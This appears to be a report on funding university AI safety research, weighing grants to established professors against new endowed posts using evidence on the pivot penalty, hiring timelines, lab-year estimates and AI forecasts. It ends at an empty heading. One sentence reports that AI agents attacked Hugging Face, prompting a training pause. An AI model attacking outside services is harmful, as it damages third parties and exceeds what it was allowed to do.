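At the University of Pennsylvania, a $14 million Whitaker award helped pay for seven new faculty members, new facilities and support for graduate students. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *$14 Million Grant Sparks Bioengineering Initiative* reports that the university added $42.8 million, or about three dollars for every dollar from Whitaker. If a safety donor could get similar terms, each donated dollar would pay for much more than the earlier $6 million example suggests. The whole project still cost about $8 million per new professor, although that includes the spending on facilities and students.

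Philanthropy Roundtable counts 22 biomedical engineering departments in the early 1990s and 80 later. The Chronicle of Philanthropy credits Whitaker with spurring 30. If both figures are right, the foundation did not directly cause roughly half of the growth. Its president, Peter Katona, argued that its grants had encouraged other universities to copy the idea, but some of those departments would presumably have appeared anyway. Shu Chien, a bioengineer at the University of California at San Diego, told the Chronicle that without Whitaker the field would have needed 20 more years to get as far. Chien admired the foundation, and nobody can test his estimate.

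The Whitaker Foundation's experience shows that a determined private funder can help establish a subject that most universities initially resist. How much the faculty posts contributed is unclear, because the foundation paid for so many other things at the same time. But its grants to individuals went mostly to people early in their careers, so it is a better precedent for hiring new safety professors than for redirecting established ones.

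A donor who pays for one or two safety chairs should not expect similar results. Whitaker helped universities create whole departments, where biomedical engineers could hire other biomedical engineers, whereas a safety professor will usually be one member of a computer science department. Professors in those departments also gained a federal funder in 2000, when Congress created a national institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering. *BME 2.0*, a look back at the field, says Whitaker probably influenced that decision. By 2006 the institute was awarding $270 million in grants a year. Without a comparable source of money for safety, new professors might have to shift their research towards whatever the NSF and companies will fund.

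Some researchers also worried that Whitaker had trained more bioengineers than there were jobs for, and Katona admitted that he sometimes worried about this too. AI safety would face the same problem if each professor trained 20 PhDs and the number of safety jobs didn't keep up.

### Newcomers after the death of a leading scientist

Supporters of new positions can also argue that newcomers are better than established researchers at changing a field. The best-known evidence is *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), which studied what happened in the life sciences after 452 eminent researchers died while still active.

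They used an algorithm that groups papers by topic to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these researchers had recently published. The average subfield contained about 76 papers when the scientist died. They then found 31,142 similar subfields in which a comparable leading scientist was still alive, and compared how publication changed in the two groups. The comparison helps separate the effect of a death from the ordinary rise and decline of research topics.

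After a scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The increase was largest among the most cited papers, with non-collaborators publishing about 38 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations and no more in the bottom quarter. They worked on the subfield's central problems but drew on ideas from outside it, and most of the growth came from papers that did not cite the dead scientist.

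Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Consistent with this, entry rose by about 13 percent after the deaths of the more highly cited scientists and by a statistically insignificant 4 percent after the deaths of the others. Leading scientists do not seem to have kept outsiders away deliberately, since only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that assess grant applications in the five years before they died, and another three edited journals.

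This suggests a risk in funding only the most famous professors. If a few of them come to dominate safety research, their students and collaborators may follow their approach while people with different ideas stay away. A new professor with her own funding might be more willing to disagree with them.

But the study gives little direct support for creating faculty posts. The entrants to the subfields were mostly outsiders, though "not necessarily novice scientists", and many could have been established researchers moving in from other topics. Such researchers resemble the recipients of pivot grants at least as much as they resemble new hires. The results do not show how many entrants had recently started faculty jobs, because an assistant professor with a few papers from her doctorate would also count as an outsider rather than a novice.

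The authors also warn against applying their findings to sciences where collaboration is structured differently. Machine learning may be one such science, since researchers can often enter a topic quickly with public code and data. AI safety is also much younger than most of the subfields in the study, so there may be fewer famous figures whom outsiders hesitate to challenge.

### What if a department won't hire in safety?

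A donor can offer to pay for a post, but the department chooses who fills it. The department may find no strong candidate, or its professors may decide that AI safety isn't a serious subject and refuse to search. Either could leave the money unspent for years.

Strong candidates have other options, including jobs at companies that offer access to the most advanced models. One way to compete is an arrangement like Grosse's at Toronto, which lets him work at Anthropic without giving up his professorship. A university that requires professors to work there five days a week may lose some of the best people. The donor can also let the department hire at any rank, so that it isn't limited to people finishing a PhD or postdoc that year.

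Universities are less likely to refuse new positions in AI safety outright than they were in biomedical engineering, because departments are already hiring in AI, and Wisconsin lists trust among the priorities of its new college. William Brody, then the president of Johns Hopkins University, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that in the 1970s and even later most universities either weren't willing to build up biomedical engineering or couldn't afford to. Many changed their minds once Whitaker offered to share the cost.

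Universities will probably accept some kinds of safety research more readily than others. Another commenter on the Amsterdam student's post expected them to be more interested in interpretability and in defending models against hostile inputs than in alignment in the strict sense. Research on the first two subjects produces experiments and conference papers that other machine-learning professors know how to judge. Someone who works on the theory of controlling systems far more capable than today's will have a harder time gaining acceptance, so a donor who mainly wants that kind of work may have to look outside computer science departments.

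A donor can reduce the risk that a gift sits unused by approaching several universities and paying only when one of them makes an appointment. If the first department's search fails, the donor has lost a hiring season but still has the money. A donor who insists on a chair at one university has much less bargaining power and may end up accepting a general AI professor with some interest in safety.

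## How soon each approach produces useful research

If a donor decides in October 2026 to fund established professors, students could be working on AI safety by spring 2027. Creating a faculty line instead would probably mean waiting until autumn 2028 for the new professor to arrive. For someone who expects AI systems to take over most research within a few years, that 18-month difference is a large part of the time left before they do.

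Existing professors' early start is useful only if their early work is good. Research in other sciences gives some reason to doubt that it will be, because papers tend to have less impact the further researchers move from their previous work, a pattern called the pivot penalty.

### From the donor's decision to the first paper

Funders can move quickly. OpenAI promised Fast Grants applicants an answer within four weeks, and Percy Liang's main grant started about four months after his planning grant. A larger call with two rounds of review, like the UK AI Security Institute's, takes longer, and the university then has to sign a contract. Six months from opening a call to paying the first student is a reasonable guess, though a slow contracts office could easily add to that.

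Once the money arrives, an existing professor can offer the project to students already in her lab, and work can start the week one of them says yes. Machine-learning researchers usually post their papers online as soon as they finish, so a first safety paper within a year of the award seems realistic. A professor who has barely heard of the alignment problem will need some months of reading first.

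A new faculty position takes longer mainly because universities hire once a year. American computing departments usually advertise in the autumn, interview in late winter and make offers in the spring, for a start in August or September. A donor who begins negotiating in October 2026 has almost certainly missed that year's hiring season, because the department needs a signed agreement and permission to hire before it can advertise. The search would then start in autumn 2027, and the professor would arrive in autumn 2028.

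That schedule assumes everything goes well. If the first search fails, the department loses a year. The chosen candidate may also ask to start a year late to finish a postdoc or spend time at a company. Even a very large gift doesn't guarantee a quick start. The University of Chicago announced its $50 million gift without a recruitment timeline.

The new professor can choose her first students in the spring before she arrives, so they start when she does. If they take six years, they will graduate in the summer of 2034.

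| | Pivot grants | New faculty line |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Funder opens a call | Donor and university start negotiating |
| Spring 2027 | Funder makes awards, current students start | Donor signs the gift agreement |
| Autumn 2027 | First papers are getting close | Department advertises the post |
| Autumn 2028 | Second year of work | Professor and first students arrive |
| Spring 2030 | Three-year grants end | Lab is still growing |
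| Summer 2034 | | First PhD student graduates |

The first PhD could come a little later if the professor recruits from outside computing, as a safety group might well do. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 PhD applications to one large public research university between 2013 and 2023. Enrolled students who had changed discipline were slower to finish, and at any given point were on average 10.7 percent less likely to graduate than comparable students who had not. They published about as much as the others and were cited about as often. This changes the estimate for AI safety only slightly, because a computer science graduate who starts a computer science PhD on safety has not changed discipline.

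A new professor can produce research before her students graduate. She may arrive with several unfinished papers, and her start-up package can pay for a postdoc and computing from the first month. But she will also be writing lectures, applying for grants and teaching beginners how to do research, so her lab will probably produce less in its first two years than later.

A department could save time by hiring someone who already runs a safety lab at another university and might bring students along. But most of that lab's research would have happened anyway at the other university.

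### The pivot penalty

*The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Hill, Yin and colleagues, is the main evidence on the quality of work after researchers change subject. It covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, across all the sciences and humanities, and tests whether papers do worse the further their authors move from their previous work.

To measure how far an author has moved, they compared the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that the same author cited over the previous three years. If *a* is the list of how often the new paper cites each journal, and *b* is the same list for the earlier papers, then

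pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It equals 1 when the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, so the pivot size is 0. It equals 0 when the two lists share no journals, so the pivot size is 1. Suppose a chemist used to divide her citations equally between two journals, and in her new paper she divides them equally between one of those and a third. The similarity is 0.5, so the pivot size is also 0.5.

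Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the most cited 5 percent in its field and year, so the baseline rate is 5 percent. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025), papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4 percent of the time, and those with the largest were hits 2.2 percent of the time. Papers with the smallest pivots also received about 30 percent more citations than the average for their field and year, while those with the largest received about 55 percent fewer.

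High-pivot papers are also harder to publish. Among about a million preprints (papers posted online before a journal has accepted them), nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, compared with only two-thirds of those with the largest. The comparison of hit rates leaves out unpublished papers, so it probably makes large pivots look better than they are.

Some of this gap could arise because researchers whose work is going badly have more reason to change subject, and their next papers might have done poorly anyway. To account for this, Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers with one another, and the gap shrank. Physics World reports that low-pivot work did 2.1 percent better and high-pivot work 1.8 percent worse. If these are percentage points, as they appear to be, the gap is 3.9 points instead of 5.2.

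A separate analysis of papers from 2005 to 2010 shows a bigger reduction. Across different researchers, moving from the smallest possible pivot to the largest was associated with a fall of 7.5 percentage points in the chance of a hit. The fall was 4.1 points when comparing papers by the same researcher, and 3.1 points when those papers were also in the same journal. Much of the 7.5-point fall therefore reflects who pivots and where they publish, but a penalty remains after accounting for both.

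Hill and colleagues also used 13,455 retracted papers to study what happens when something outside researchers' control pushes them to change direction. A scientist who has built on a paper that turns out to be unreliable has a reason to move, even if her own work was going well. After the retractions, researchers who had cited such a paper at least twice moved further than similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. Their pivot size rose by 0.037, and their chance of writing a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points.

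Some of that fall, which is large for such a small move, may come from researchers losing the foundation of their earlier work rather than from changing subject, so the retractions are better evidence that the penalty exists than of its size. They are also a poor match for a pivot grant, because a professor who accepts money to work on AI safety has chosen to move and her earlier research is still sound.

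### COVID-19 and funded papers

The COVID-19 pandemic is a closer parallel, because a new and urgent subject attracted researchers who already had successful careers. Hill and colleagues, for example, give a pivot size of 0.95 to a researcher who had studied the mathematics of urban crime and in 2020 wrote about forecasting the spread of the virus. A researcher who moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a COVID-19 vaccine scored 0.51, and one who already worked on coronaviruses scored 0.18.

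Physics World reports that the analysis covered about 83,000 COVID-19 papers and 2.63 million others from 2020. The papers had not had time to collect citations, so the researchers judged them by the share of hits among past papers in the same journals. COVID-19 papers did better than average by this measure, but they did worse the further their authors had moved from their earlier research.

The penalty was less widespread among COVID-19 papers than among other papers from 2020. Larger pivots were associated with lower impact in 59.5 percent of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with 89.5 percent for the others. Some of these fields had as few as 20 COVID-19 papers, so chance may explain part of the difference. The result is still mildly encouraging for funders, because it suggests that strong demand for a subject can make up for some of the newcomers' lack of experience. AI safety is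 attracting plenty of attention in 2026, though far less than COVID-19 did in 2020.

Money does not seem to remove the penalty, which appeared both among papers that acknowledged a grant and among those that didn't. Funded papers also tended to involve smaller pivots, which makes sense if most grants pay people to do what they are already known for. But the grant a paper acknowledges may not have been for changing subject. A biologist might have written about the virus while funded by an old grant for other work. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether a generous grant, with time to read and a good collaborator, would help a professor do better in a new subject.

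### Does the penalty apply to machine learning?

The measure works least well in computing. Of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, 93.5 percent showed a penalty, and the three largest exceptions were distributed computing, computer hardware and a miscellaneous computing category. Hill and colleagues point out that these are small parts of computer science, and that the larger computing fields show the usual penalty.

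They also describe a problem that affects all of computer science. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and databases treat each year's proceedings as a separate journal. If a professor cited papers from a 2023 conference last year and papers from the 2025 edition of the same conference this year, she appears to have changed topics, even if she is still working on the same thing. Someone who keeps up with the newest results will appear to change topics especially often, and may also write highly cited papers. This could hide a real penalty for changing topics in machine learning or distort its size, and the published results don't show which.

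A second difficulty is that the measure may barely detect a change of subject within machine learning. A professor who moves from image recognition to interpretability still trains neural networks, runs experiments on the same kind of hardware, submits to the same conferences and would cite many of the same venues. She should largely escape the penalty if it comes mostly from unfamiliar methods and readers who don't know the author. But if it comes from not knowing which questions are worth asking, she could suffer the full penalty even though the measure shows almost no pivot.

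A rough upper estimate for a professor who keeps her methods is possible. When researchers switched between the 22 broadest fields in the database, their average pivot size rose from about 0.5 to about 0.7. Using the 4.1-point fall within one researcher's work,

0.2 × 4.1 = 0.8 percentage points

Compared with an average hit rate of 5 percent, she would write about one-sixth fewer hits. Hill and colleagues estimate the loss from such a switch at about 40 percent, but their figure also reflects differences between the people who switch and those who don't. One-sixth may well be too pessimistic for a machine-learning professor who takes up interpretability or robustness, because she stays within computer science. It could be too optimistic for a professor who moves to the theory of controlling systems much more capable than today's, or for the economists in AISI's programme if they want machine-learning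 researchers to read their work.

Citations also don't reliably measure how useful research is to a safety donor. A paper on classifiers that fail on altered pictures might get a thousand citations and do nothing for the problems the donor has in mind, while a method that two AI companies adopt might get 30. This matters when choosing grantees, because a professor who wants to protect her citation record has a reason to pick the safety topic closest to her old work and to overstate its relevance to safety.

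Dashun Wang, who led the study with Benjamin Jones, told Physics World that changing direction puts researchers at a disadvantage "at least initially". The study can't show how long the disadvantage lasts, because it compares each paper only with the researcher's work from the previous three years. After three years on safety, a professor's next safety paper counts as a small pivot or none. If professors improve with practice, a four-year grant gives them time to get past their worst year, which is all a one-year grant would fund.

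Wang suggests that institutions support researchers who pivot with funding, protected time or a partner who is already established in the new field. A funder could include money in a pivot grant for a postdoc who has already done safety research. The postdoc would know which problems other people have tried, and the professor would know how to run a project and publish the results. This would be a cheap precaution, at around $66,500 a year plus benefits.

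A new faculty member avoids the pivot penalty only if she has already worked on safety. Hill and colleagues found the penalty even among researchers in the first three years of their careers, so a department that hires a promising computer vision researcher because she plans to switch to safety faces both the penalty and a two-year wait.

### Lab-years from $6 million

Lab-years are a useful way to compare the two approaches over time. One lab-year is one research group working on safety for one year. In the following illustration, a funder spends $6 million on each approach. The percentages are assumptions, chosen to show which of them matter most.

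On one side, the donor makes four three-year grants of $500,000 a year to established professors. Each professor puts half of her lab on safety, and 60 percent of that work would not have happened without the grant. The work starts after six months and ends at year 3.5:

4 labs × 3 years × 0.5 of each lab × 0.6 additional = 3.6 lab-years

On the other side, the donor endows one faculty line. The professor arrives at the end of year 2, runs her lab at half strength for two years and then at full strength, with everyone working on safety. Half of this work is additional. By the end of year *t*, once the lab is at full strength, the total is

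0.5 × [(2 × 0.5) + (t − 4)] = 0.5 × (t − 3) lab-years

When the grants end, at year 3.5, the line has produced less than 0.4 additional lab-years. It reaches 3.6 when

0.5 × (t − 3) = 3.6, so t = 10.2

The new position therefore overtakes the grants at about year 10. If 90 percent of the new professor's work is additional, the equation becomes 0.9 × (t − 3) = 3.6, and the position overtakes the grants at year 7.

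These figures assume that all four established professors drop safety on the day their grants end, which is unlikely. During the grants they produce 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2 additional lab-years each year. If a fifth of that survives on other funding, they go on adding 0.24 a year:

3.6 + 0.24 × (t − 3.5) = 0.5 × (t − 3), so t = 16.4

| Share of the new professor's work that is additional | Share of the redirected work that survives | Year in which the line overtakes the grants |
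|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 7 |
| 90% | one-fifth | about 8 |
| 50% | none | about 10 |
| 50% | one-fifth | about 16 |

At 50 percent additionality, the new faculty line never catches up if more than about 42 percent of the redirected work continues, because the four existing professors keep adding lab-years at least as fast as the new one does. Two of the four continuing at the same level would be enough.

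The result is just as sensitive to how much of each lab the grants redirect. Assume that no redirected work survives. If the professors redirect only a fifth of their labs to safety, about the share of time that Liang, Levine and Dragan offered, the grants yield 1.44 lab-years and the faculty line overtakes them before year 6. If they redirect their whole labs, the grants yield 7.2 lab-years and the faculty line doesn't catch up until year 17. Redirecting whole labs may be feasible at this price, since $500,000 a year is more than a typical professor in a mid-sized department raises from all outside sources.

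By comparison, the pivot penalty makes little difference. Reducing the grants' 3.6 lab-years by a sixth, to 3.0, moves the crossover from year 10 to year 9. A failed search delays the new professor by a year, which moves the crossover back to year 10.

The comparison overstates the case for the faculty line because it credits the new professor with a full lab, although the endowment leaves only $87,000 a year for one. If the lab costs $300,000 a year to run, she has to find the other $213,000 elsewhere. The start-up package will cover some of this at first. A donor need not worry about money that comes from the National Science Foundation, but other safety funders could have spent theirs on more pivot grants. At the same rates, $213,000 a year spent on pivot grants would yield about 0.13 additional lab-years a year, which would move the crossover from year 10 to about year 13.

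By year 25, the new faculty position has produced 11 additional lab-years, and its endowment continues to pay a professor after that. This advantage may not matter if human safety researchers are no longer needed in 2051.

### How long until AI systems do the research?

AI companies are trying to automate AI research, including safety research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, and wrote that such a system could also be an automated safety or alignment researcher. By its own measurements, OpenAI had built a "research intern" by September 2026, a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

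Independent forecasters disagree by decades about how soon AI will advance. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, tries to predict when an automated coder will arrive. It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

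AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again in August 2026, when it estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75 percent of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, was more cautious and gave a 60 percent chance that one would arrive by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. All of these forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. Regulation or a voluntary slowdown would push the dates back.

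*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives much later dates. The institute asked a panel of experts when, if ever, artificial general intelligence will arrive. Their median was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. Part of the disagreement comes from what was asked, because a system could replace programmers long before it matched people at everything else.

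The table below compares the lab-year illustration with these dates. It assumes that the donor decides in October 2026, that half of the new professor's work is additional, and that no redirected work continues after the grants end. If a forecast gives only a year, the table uses the middle of that year.

| Date | Forecast or target | Lab-years from the grants | Lab-years from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
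| March 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated researcher | 1.1 | 0 |
| Mid-2028 | Kokotajlo's April median for an automated coder | 1.5 | 0 |
| Mid-2030 | Lifland's April median for an automated coder | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 2039 | 25 percent chance of general AI, Forecasting Research Institute experts | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 2050 | Median for general AI, same experts | 3.6 | 10.4 |

If OpenAI meets its target for building an automated researcher, that system will exist before a professor in a newly created position starts work. Her lab would not catch up with the research funded by grants to existing professors until late 2036.

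### Will it still be worth training people in 2034?

The case against training that finishes late is that AI may automate alignment research first. If by 2030 an AI company can run thousands of copies of a system that does this research as well as a good postdoc, a student who graduates in 2034 will add very little. Research done before 2030 could still matter a great deal, because companies would need ways to check whether the automated researchers are honest and competent before relying on their results. On this view, a donor should buy as much research as possible in the next three years, and an endowment that pays out 4.5 percent a year is close to the worst way to do that.

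One reply is that automating most of the work makes the remaining human part more valuable. At OpenAI, coding agents now put in 3.1 working days for each day worked by a person in the research organisation. But OpenAI reported that people "still set our research priorities" and that high-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If this continues, the field will need people who can choose problems and notice when an automated result is wrong, and training them will take some years.

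People may not stay better than AI systems for long at choosing research directions. AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI systems' judgement about which experiments are worth running. In those results, Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, matched expert humans on tasks where the answer can be checked. The choice of a direction for safety research is harder to check, so people might stay ahead for longer there. But a donor would be unwise to base a 30-year plan on people always being better at it.

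A second reply is that the forecasts are too unstable to plan around. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year in about three months, roughly the time it takes to negotiate a gift agreement. However, the AI Futures Project found that three methods of predicting when an automated coder will arrive gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group admits that its choices may have been biased towards its existing views.

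The possibility of a slowdown in AI development also strengthens the case for new faculty positions. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks is too short to matter to a university, but a pause of several years would give a new professor time to build a lab and train students who could then work in the field.

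A donor can see how much these doubts matter by imagining only two futures. In one, automation arrives in mid-2030 and human-run safety labs add nothing afterwards. In the other, this happens in mid-2050. The four grants produce 3.6 additional lab-years in either case, while the line produces 0.4 in the first and 10.4 in the second. If *p* is the probability of the first future, the line is better on average when

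0.4p + 10.4(1 − p) > 3.6

which is true whenever *p* is below about 68 percent. So a donor who thinks early automation is more likely than not could still reasonably pay for a faculty line.

But if a fifth of the redirected work survives after the grants end, the grants produce about 8.5 lab-years by mid-2050, and the line is better only when *p* is below about 37 percent. Halstead's 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 falls between the two thresholds, although an automated coder would not necessarily put safety researchers out of work. A donor who shares his view of AI progress would therefore choose the line if established professors nearly always stop working on safety when the grants end, and the grants if one in five continues.

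## What would have happened without the money

The lab-year comparison assumed that 60 percent of the grant-funded work, and half of the new professor's work, would not have happened without the donor. These percentages are guesses about additionality, which can be written as

additionality = (safety work with the gift − safety work without it) / work credited to the gift

Suppose a professor reports ten papers written under a safety grant, and she would have written six of them anyway. The grant's additionality is then (10 − 6) / 10, or 40 percent. Additionality is zero if the grant has no effect on what research gets done. It can exceed 100 percent, for example if the grant draws in a colleague who then works on safety with other money.

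A donor can never observe the six papers that would have been written without the grant, only the ten that were written with it. Researchers usually compare funded applicants with those who narrowly missed out instead, as they have done at the US National Institutes of Health. The UK AI Security Institute could do something similar at little cost, by checking in two years how many of the 41 shortlisted teams it turned down did the work anyway. For now, estimates for AI safety have to rely on evidence from other fields and the details of individual gifts.

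### When a grant pays for work that was coming anyway

A grant adds little to a professor's own work on safety if they were already turning to it, but it could still add a lot by drawing in other people. Stuart Russell had turned to safety before his Berkeley grant, so the grant's effect depends on how many people in and around his group would have worked on safety without it, which is hard to infer from his own commitment.

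The donor may also pay for a project that another funder would have supported. That funder can then spend its money on something else, so the donation isn't necessarily wasted. If a private donor took over one of AISI's 60 projects, AISI could fund one of the 41 it had turned down. The donor would in effect have paid for AISI's 61st choice, and the loss would be the difference in quality between the two projects. The loss is greater if the other funder doesn't specialise in safety. The National Science Foundation, for example, would probably spend the money it saved on some other part of computing.

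Relabelling is harder to detect, because a professor can stretch the term "AI safety" a long way without lying. A funder can catch some of it by asking which students will change projects, who will join, and what the lab will stop doing. A lab whose students are all busy cannot take on a new subject unless it grows or drops something, so a professor who plans no hires and can't name anything she would drop is probably describing work she already does. A reviewer could also compare the proposal with her last few papers, which would take an afternoon and should catch the most obvious cases.

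Strict rules against relabelling, such as those of Schmidt Sciences, may favour people already in the field, who are also the most likely to have done the work without the money. A funder who wants to support work that would not otherwise happen has to accept some applicants with little record in safety research, and some of those grants will turn out badly.

### Chairs for professors already on the faculty

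The gift that funded the Penn State professorship did not add a professor. The college gave the professorship to Mish Velikov, who had joined in 2019 and received tenure in 2025. The donor's early pledge comes to $50,000 a year, and Cropp reports that Velikov's department chair expects him to spend the professorship's resources on AI models, computing and data. That may well improve his research, and the donor achieved his aim of sustaining work already under way. But a safety donor who signed the same terms in the hope of adding a researcher would instead have paid for an existing researcher's computing.

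Oxford's new chair in AI is similar. The University of Oxford's *Oxford establishes Ashall Professorship in Artificial Intelligence following Ashall donation* names the first holder as Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher for more than 30 years and already a professor in the university's computer science department. Oxford matched the donation from its Endowment Challenge Fund. It did not say whether it would fill Wooldridge's previous post, so the gift may have added a professor or may only have paid for an existing one. The gift could also make a difference much later, because an endowed post is harder to leave empty when its holder retires. It may protect a professorship that a future dean would otherwise have cut.

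Neither professorship is in AI safety, and two announcements can't show how often universities choose insiders. Canada has better figures. In 2000 its government began paying for 2,000 university research chairs, at a cost of 300 million Canadian dollars a year, to attract and retain leading researchers. A senior chair brings the university C$200,000 a year for seven years. In *What Is the Cost of Retaining and Attracting Exceptional Talents?*, Courty and Sim followed 230 senior chairholders in Ontario and British Columbia between 2000 and 2010. Of these, 144 (63 percent) already worked at the university that nominated them. The sample leaves out many lower-paid chairholders in Ontario, so the true share could differ somewhat.

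SSHRC's *Evaluation of the Canada Research Chairs Program (CRCP)* (2023) reports that universities used about 46 percent of chairs to attract researchers in the first ten years and 14 percent in the last ten. Yves Gingras, a Canadian sociologist of science, had expected the share of outsiders to rise, though he thought it natural for universities to begin with their own best professors to avoid losing them. The figures probably exaggerate the fall, because some universities recruited people with the promise of a chair and nominated them only after they had arrived, so the records count them as insiders.

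Appointing an insider still adds something if she would otherwise have left, and keeping people was one of the Canadian programme's aims. The pay records make it doubtful that many were about to leave. Courty and Sim compared chairholders with similar professors who had no chair, and found that an internal appointment raised pay by only 6.3 percent on average. About 60 percent of the initial gain had disappeared by the fifth year. It is possible, though, that small raises were enough to keep people.

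In the same records, universities reported spending 55 to 71 percent of the senior grants on chairholders' salaries, or at least C$110,000 a year per chair. Raises accounted for only about 5 percent of the grant money, or C$10,000 a year per chair. Most of the difference presumably replaced salary that the universities were already paying. Courty and Sim could not trace the savings or rule out that a large part went into general budgets. Some of the savings may have paid for other professors, but nothing required them to work in the chairholder's subject.

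Retention is a stronger reason to fund a chair in machine learning today than it was to fund chairs at Canadian universities in the 2000s, because AI companies now compete for the same people. If a chair kept a safety professor from leaving for a product job, none of her subsequent safety research would have happened without it. But a 6 percent raise would probably not keep her, and if she left for a company's safety team instead, much of her research would continue there.

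### The same hire, or the same person from elsewhere

Requiring a university to create a new post does not guarantee more safety research. Suppose a department plans to fill four AI posts and would have given one of them to a safety researcher. A donor then pays for a fifth post, restricted to safety. The department puts its safety candidate in the donor's post and gives the freed post to a robotics researcher. It now has one more professor than planned, as the donor required, but no more safety professors than it would have had anyway.

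A university like Wisconsin, with its 50 new posts, is more likely to hire a safety researcher without a donor's money than a department that has never interviewed one. A donor can ask to see the department's hiring plan for the next three years and its shortlists from the last few searches. The plan may change, but a department that has repeatedly passed over safety researchers probably would not have hired one without the money.

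The new professor may also leave a safety job somewhere else. When Canada announced its research chairs, CAUT, the union for university teachers, estimated that ten universities would receive almost two-thirds of them, and worried that large universities would poach from small ones. Few people in AI safety are ready for a faculty job, so a well-funded chair at a famous university could easily poach from a smaller one.

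How much the field gains from a new faculty position depends on what happens to the job the new professor leaves. If she was an assistant professor of safety and her old department replaces her with a database researcher, the field gains nothing except perhaps better students for her. If she leaves a company's safety team, the company will probably replace her with another safety researcher, so the field gains roughly one newcomer as well as the students the professor trains. The gain is largest when she would otherwise have left safety altogether, but a department can't easily select for that. It would have to ask candidates what they would do if rejected, and they would soon learn to say they would leave the field.

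### Do universities cut their own spending?

A university can spend a gift as the donor requires while moving its own funds from the supported activity to something else. An auditor who checked only the gift account would find nothing wrong. *Did the Fiscal Stimulus Work for Universities?* distinguishes this reallocation from misusing a federal grant, which would violate the grant's terms.

In theory, a donation can replace a university's own spending dollar for dollar. In *Patents in the University*, Scotchmer analysed universities that fund research partly from licensing income and partly from sponsors. She showed that a sponsor who wants more research than the university's own target ends up paying for all of it. Similarly, if a university intends to spend $300,000 a year on AI safety and a donor offers $270,000, the university can cut its own contribution to $30,000 and still meet its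 target. Total spending rises only if the donor gives more than $300,000, at which point the university contributes nothing.

Scotchmer found that requiring the university to match the sponsor's money can reduce the problem. The Whitaker Foundation required matches in biomedical engineering. But Oxford matched the Ashall gift and still appointed a sitting professor. A match should therefore pay for something the donor can count, such as a second post or a fixed number of students. Otherwise, a university may offer a salary it already pays as its match.

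When universities receive outside money, they seem to use it to replace only part of their own, at least when the money pays for students. *Does external funding of academic research crowd out institutional support?* (Connolly, 1997) describes the evidence on nonprofit organisations as mixed, but reports that most studies find that more money from one source reduces contributions from others. *How Would Universities Respond to Increased Federal Support for Graduate Students?* (Ehrenberg, Rees and Brewer, 1993) measured the effect at 200 American universities by testing whether those that gained outside support for science and engineering students between autumn 1983 and autumn 1984 cut the number they paid for themselves. Comparing each university with itself a year earlier kept lasting differences in wealth and prestige from distorting the result.

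For every 100 additional students paid for by outside funders, universities supported 22 to 23 fewer with their own money. The estimate was about 48 in the physical sciences and 20 in engineering. In the mathematical sciences, which probably included computing, it was about 10 and could easily have been due to chance. The cuts appeared only at the largest research universities, where a safety donor is most likely to look for a famous professor.

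The true replacement may be smaller, because the data recorded only each student's main source of support. A student whose new fellowship was slightly larger than the university's contribution counted as a loss of university funding even if the university kept paying. Universities also moved much of what they saved on research assistants into teaching assistantships and fellowships. The figures are more than 40 years old, and a single year's change can't show what a university does over a decade.

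This figure overstates the loss to a safety donor. The four pivot grants in the earlier example support 12 students, so at a rate of 22 to 23 per 100, the universities would support nearly three fewer of their own. Few departments pay for safety students, so hardly any of those three would have worked on safety rather than in fields such as databases or computer vision. This report counts only safety work as additional, so the grants would lose almost none of their additionality. A donor who cares about science in general should subtract the three students, but a safety donor should subtract only those who would have worked on safety. That number will grow if universities start paying for safety students themselves.

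Ehrenberg and his colleagues also expected universities to replace less of their own money when outside support looked permanent, because a lasting increase makes the university richer while a temporary one is a windfall. They could not test this. If they are right, this favours an endowment over a three-year grant, though their data covered students, not professors.

### Steven Byrnes's case against endowed safety chairs

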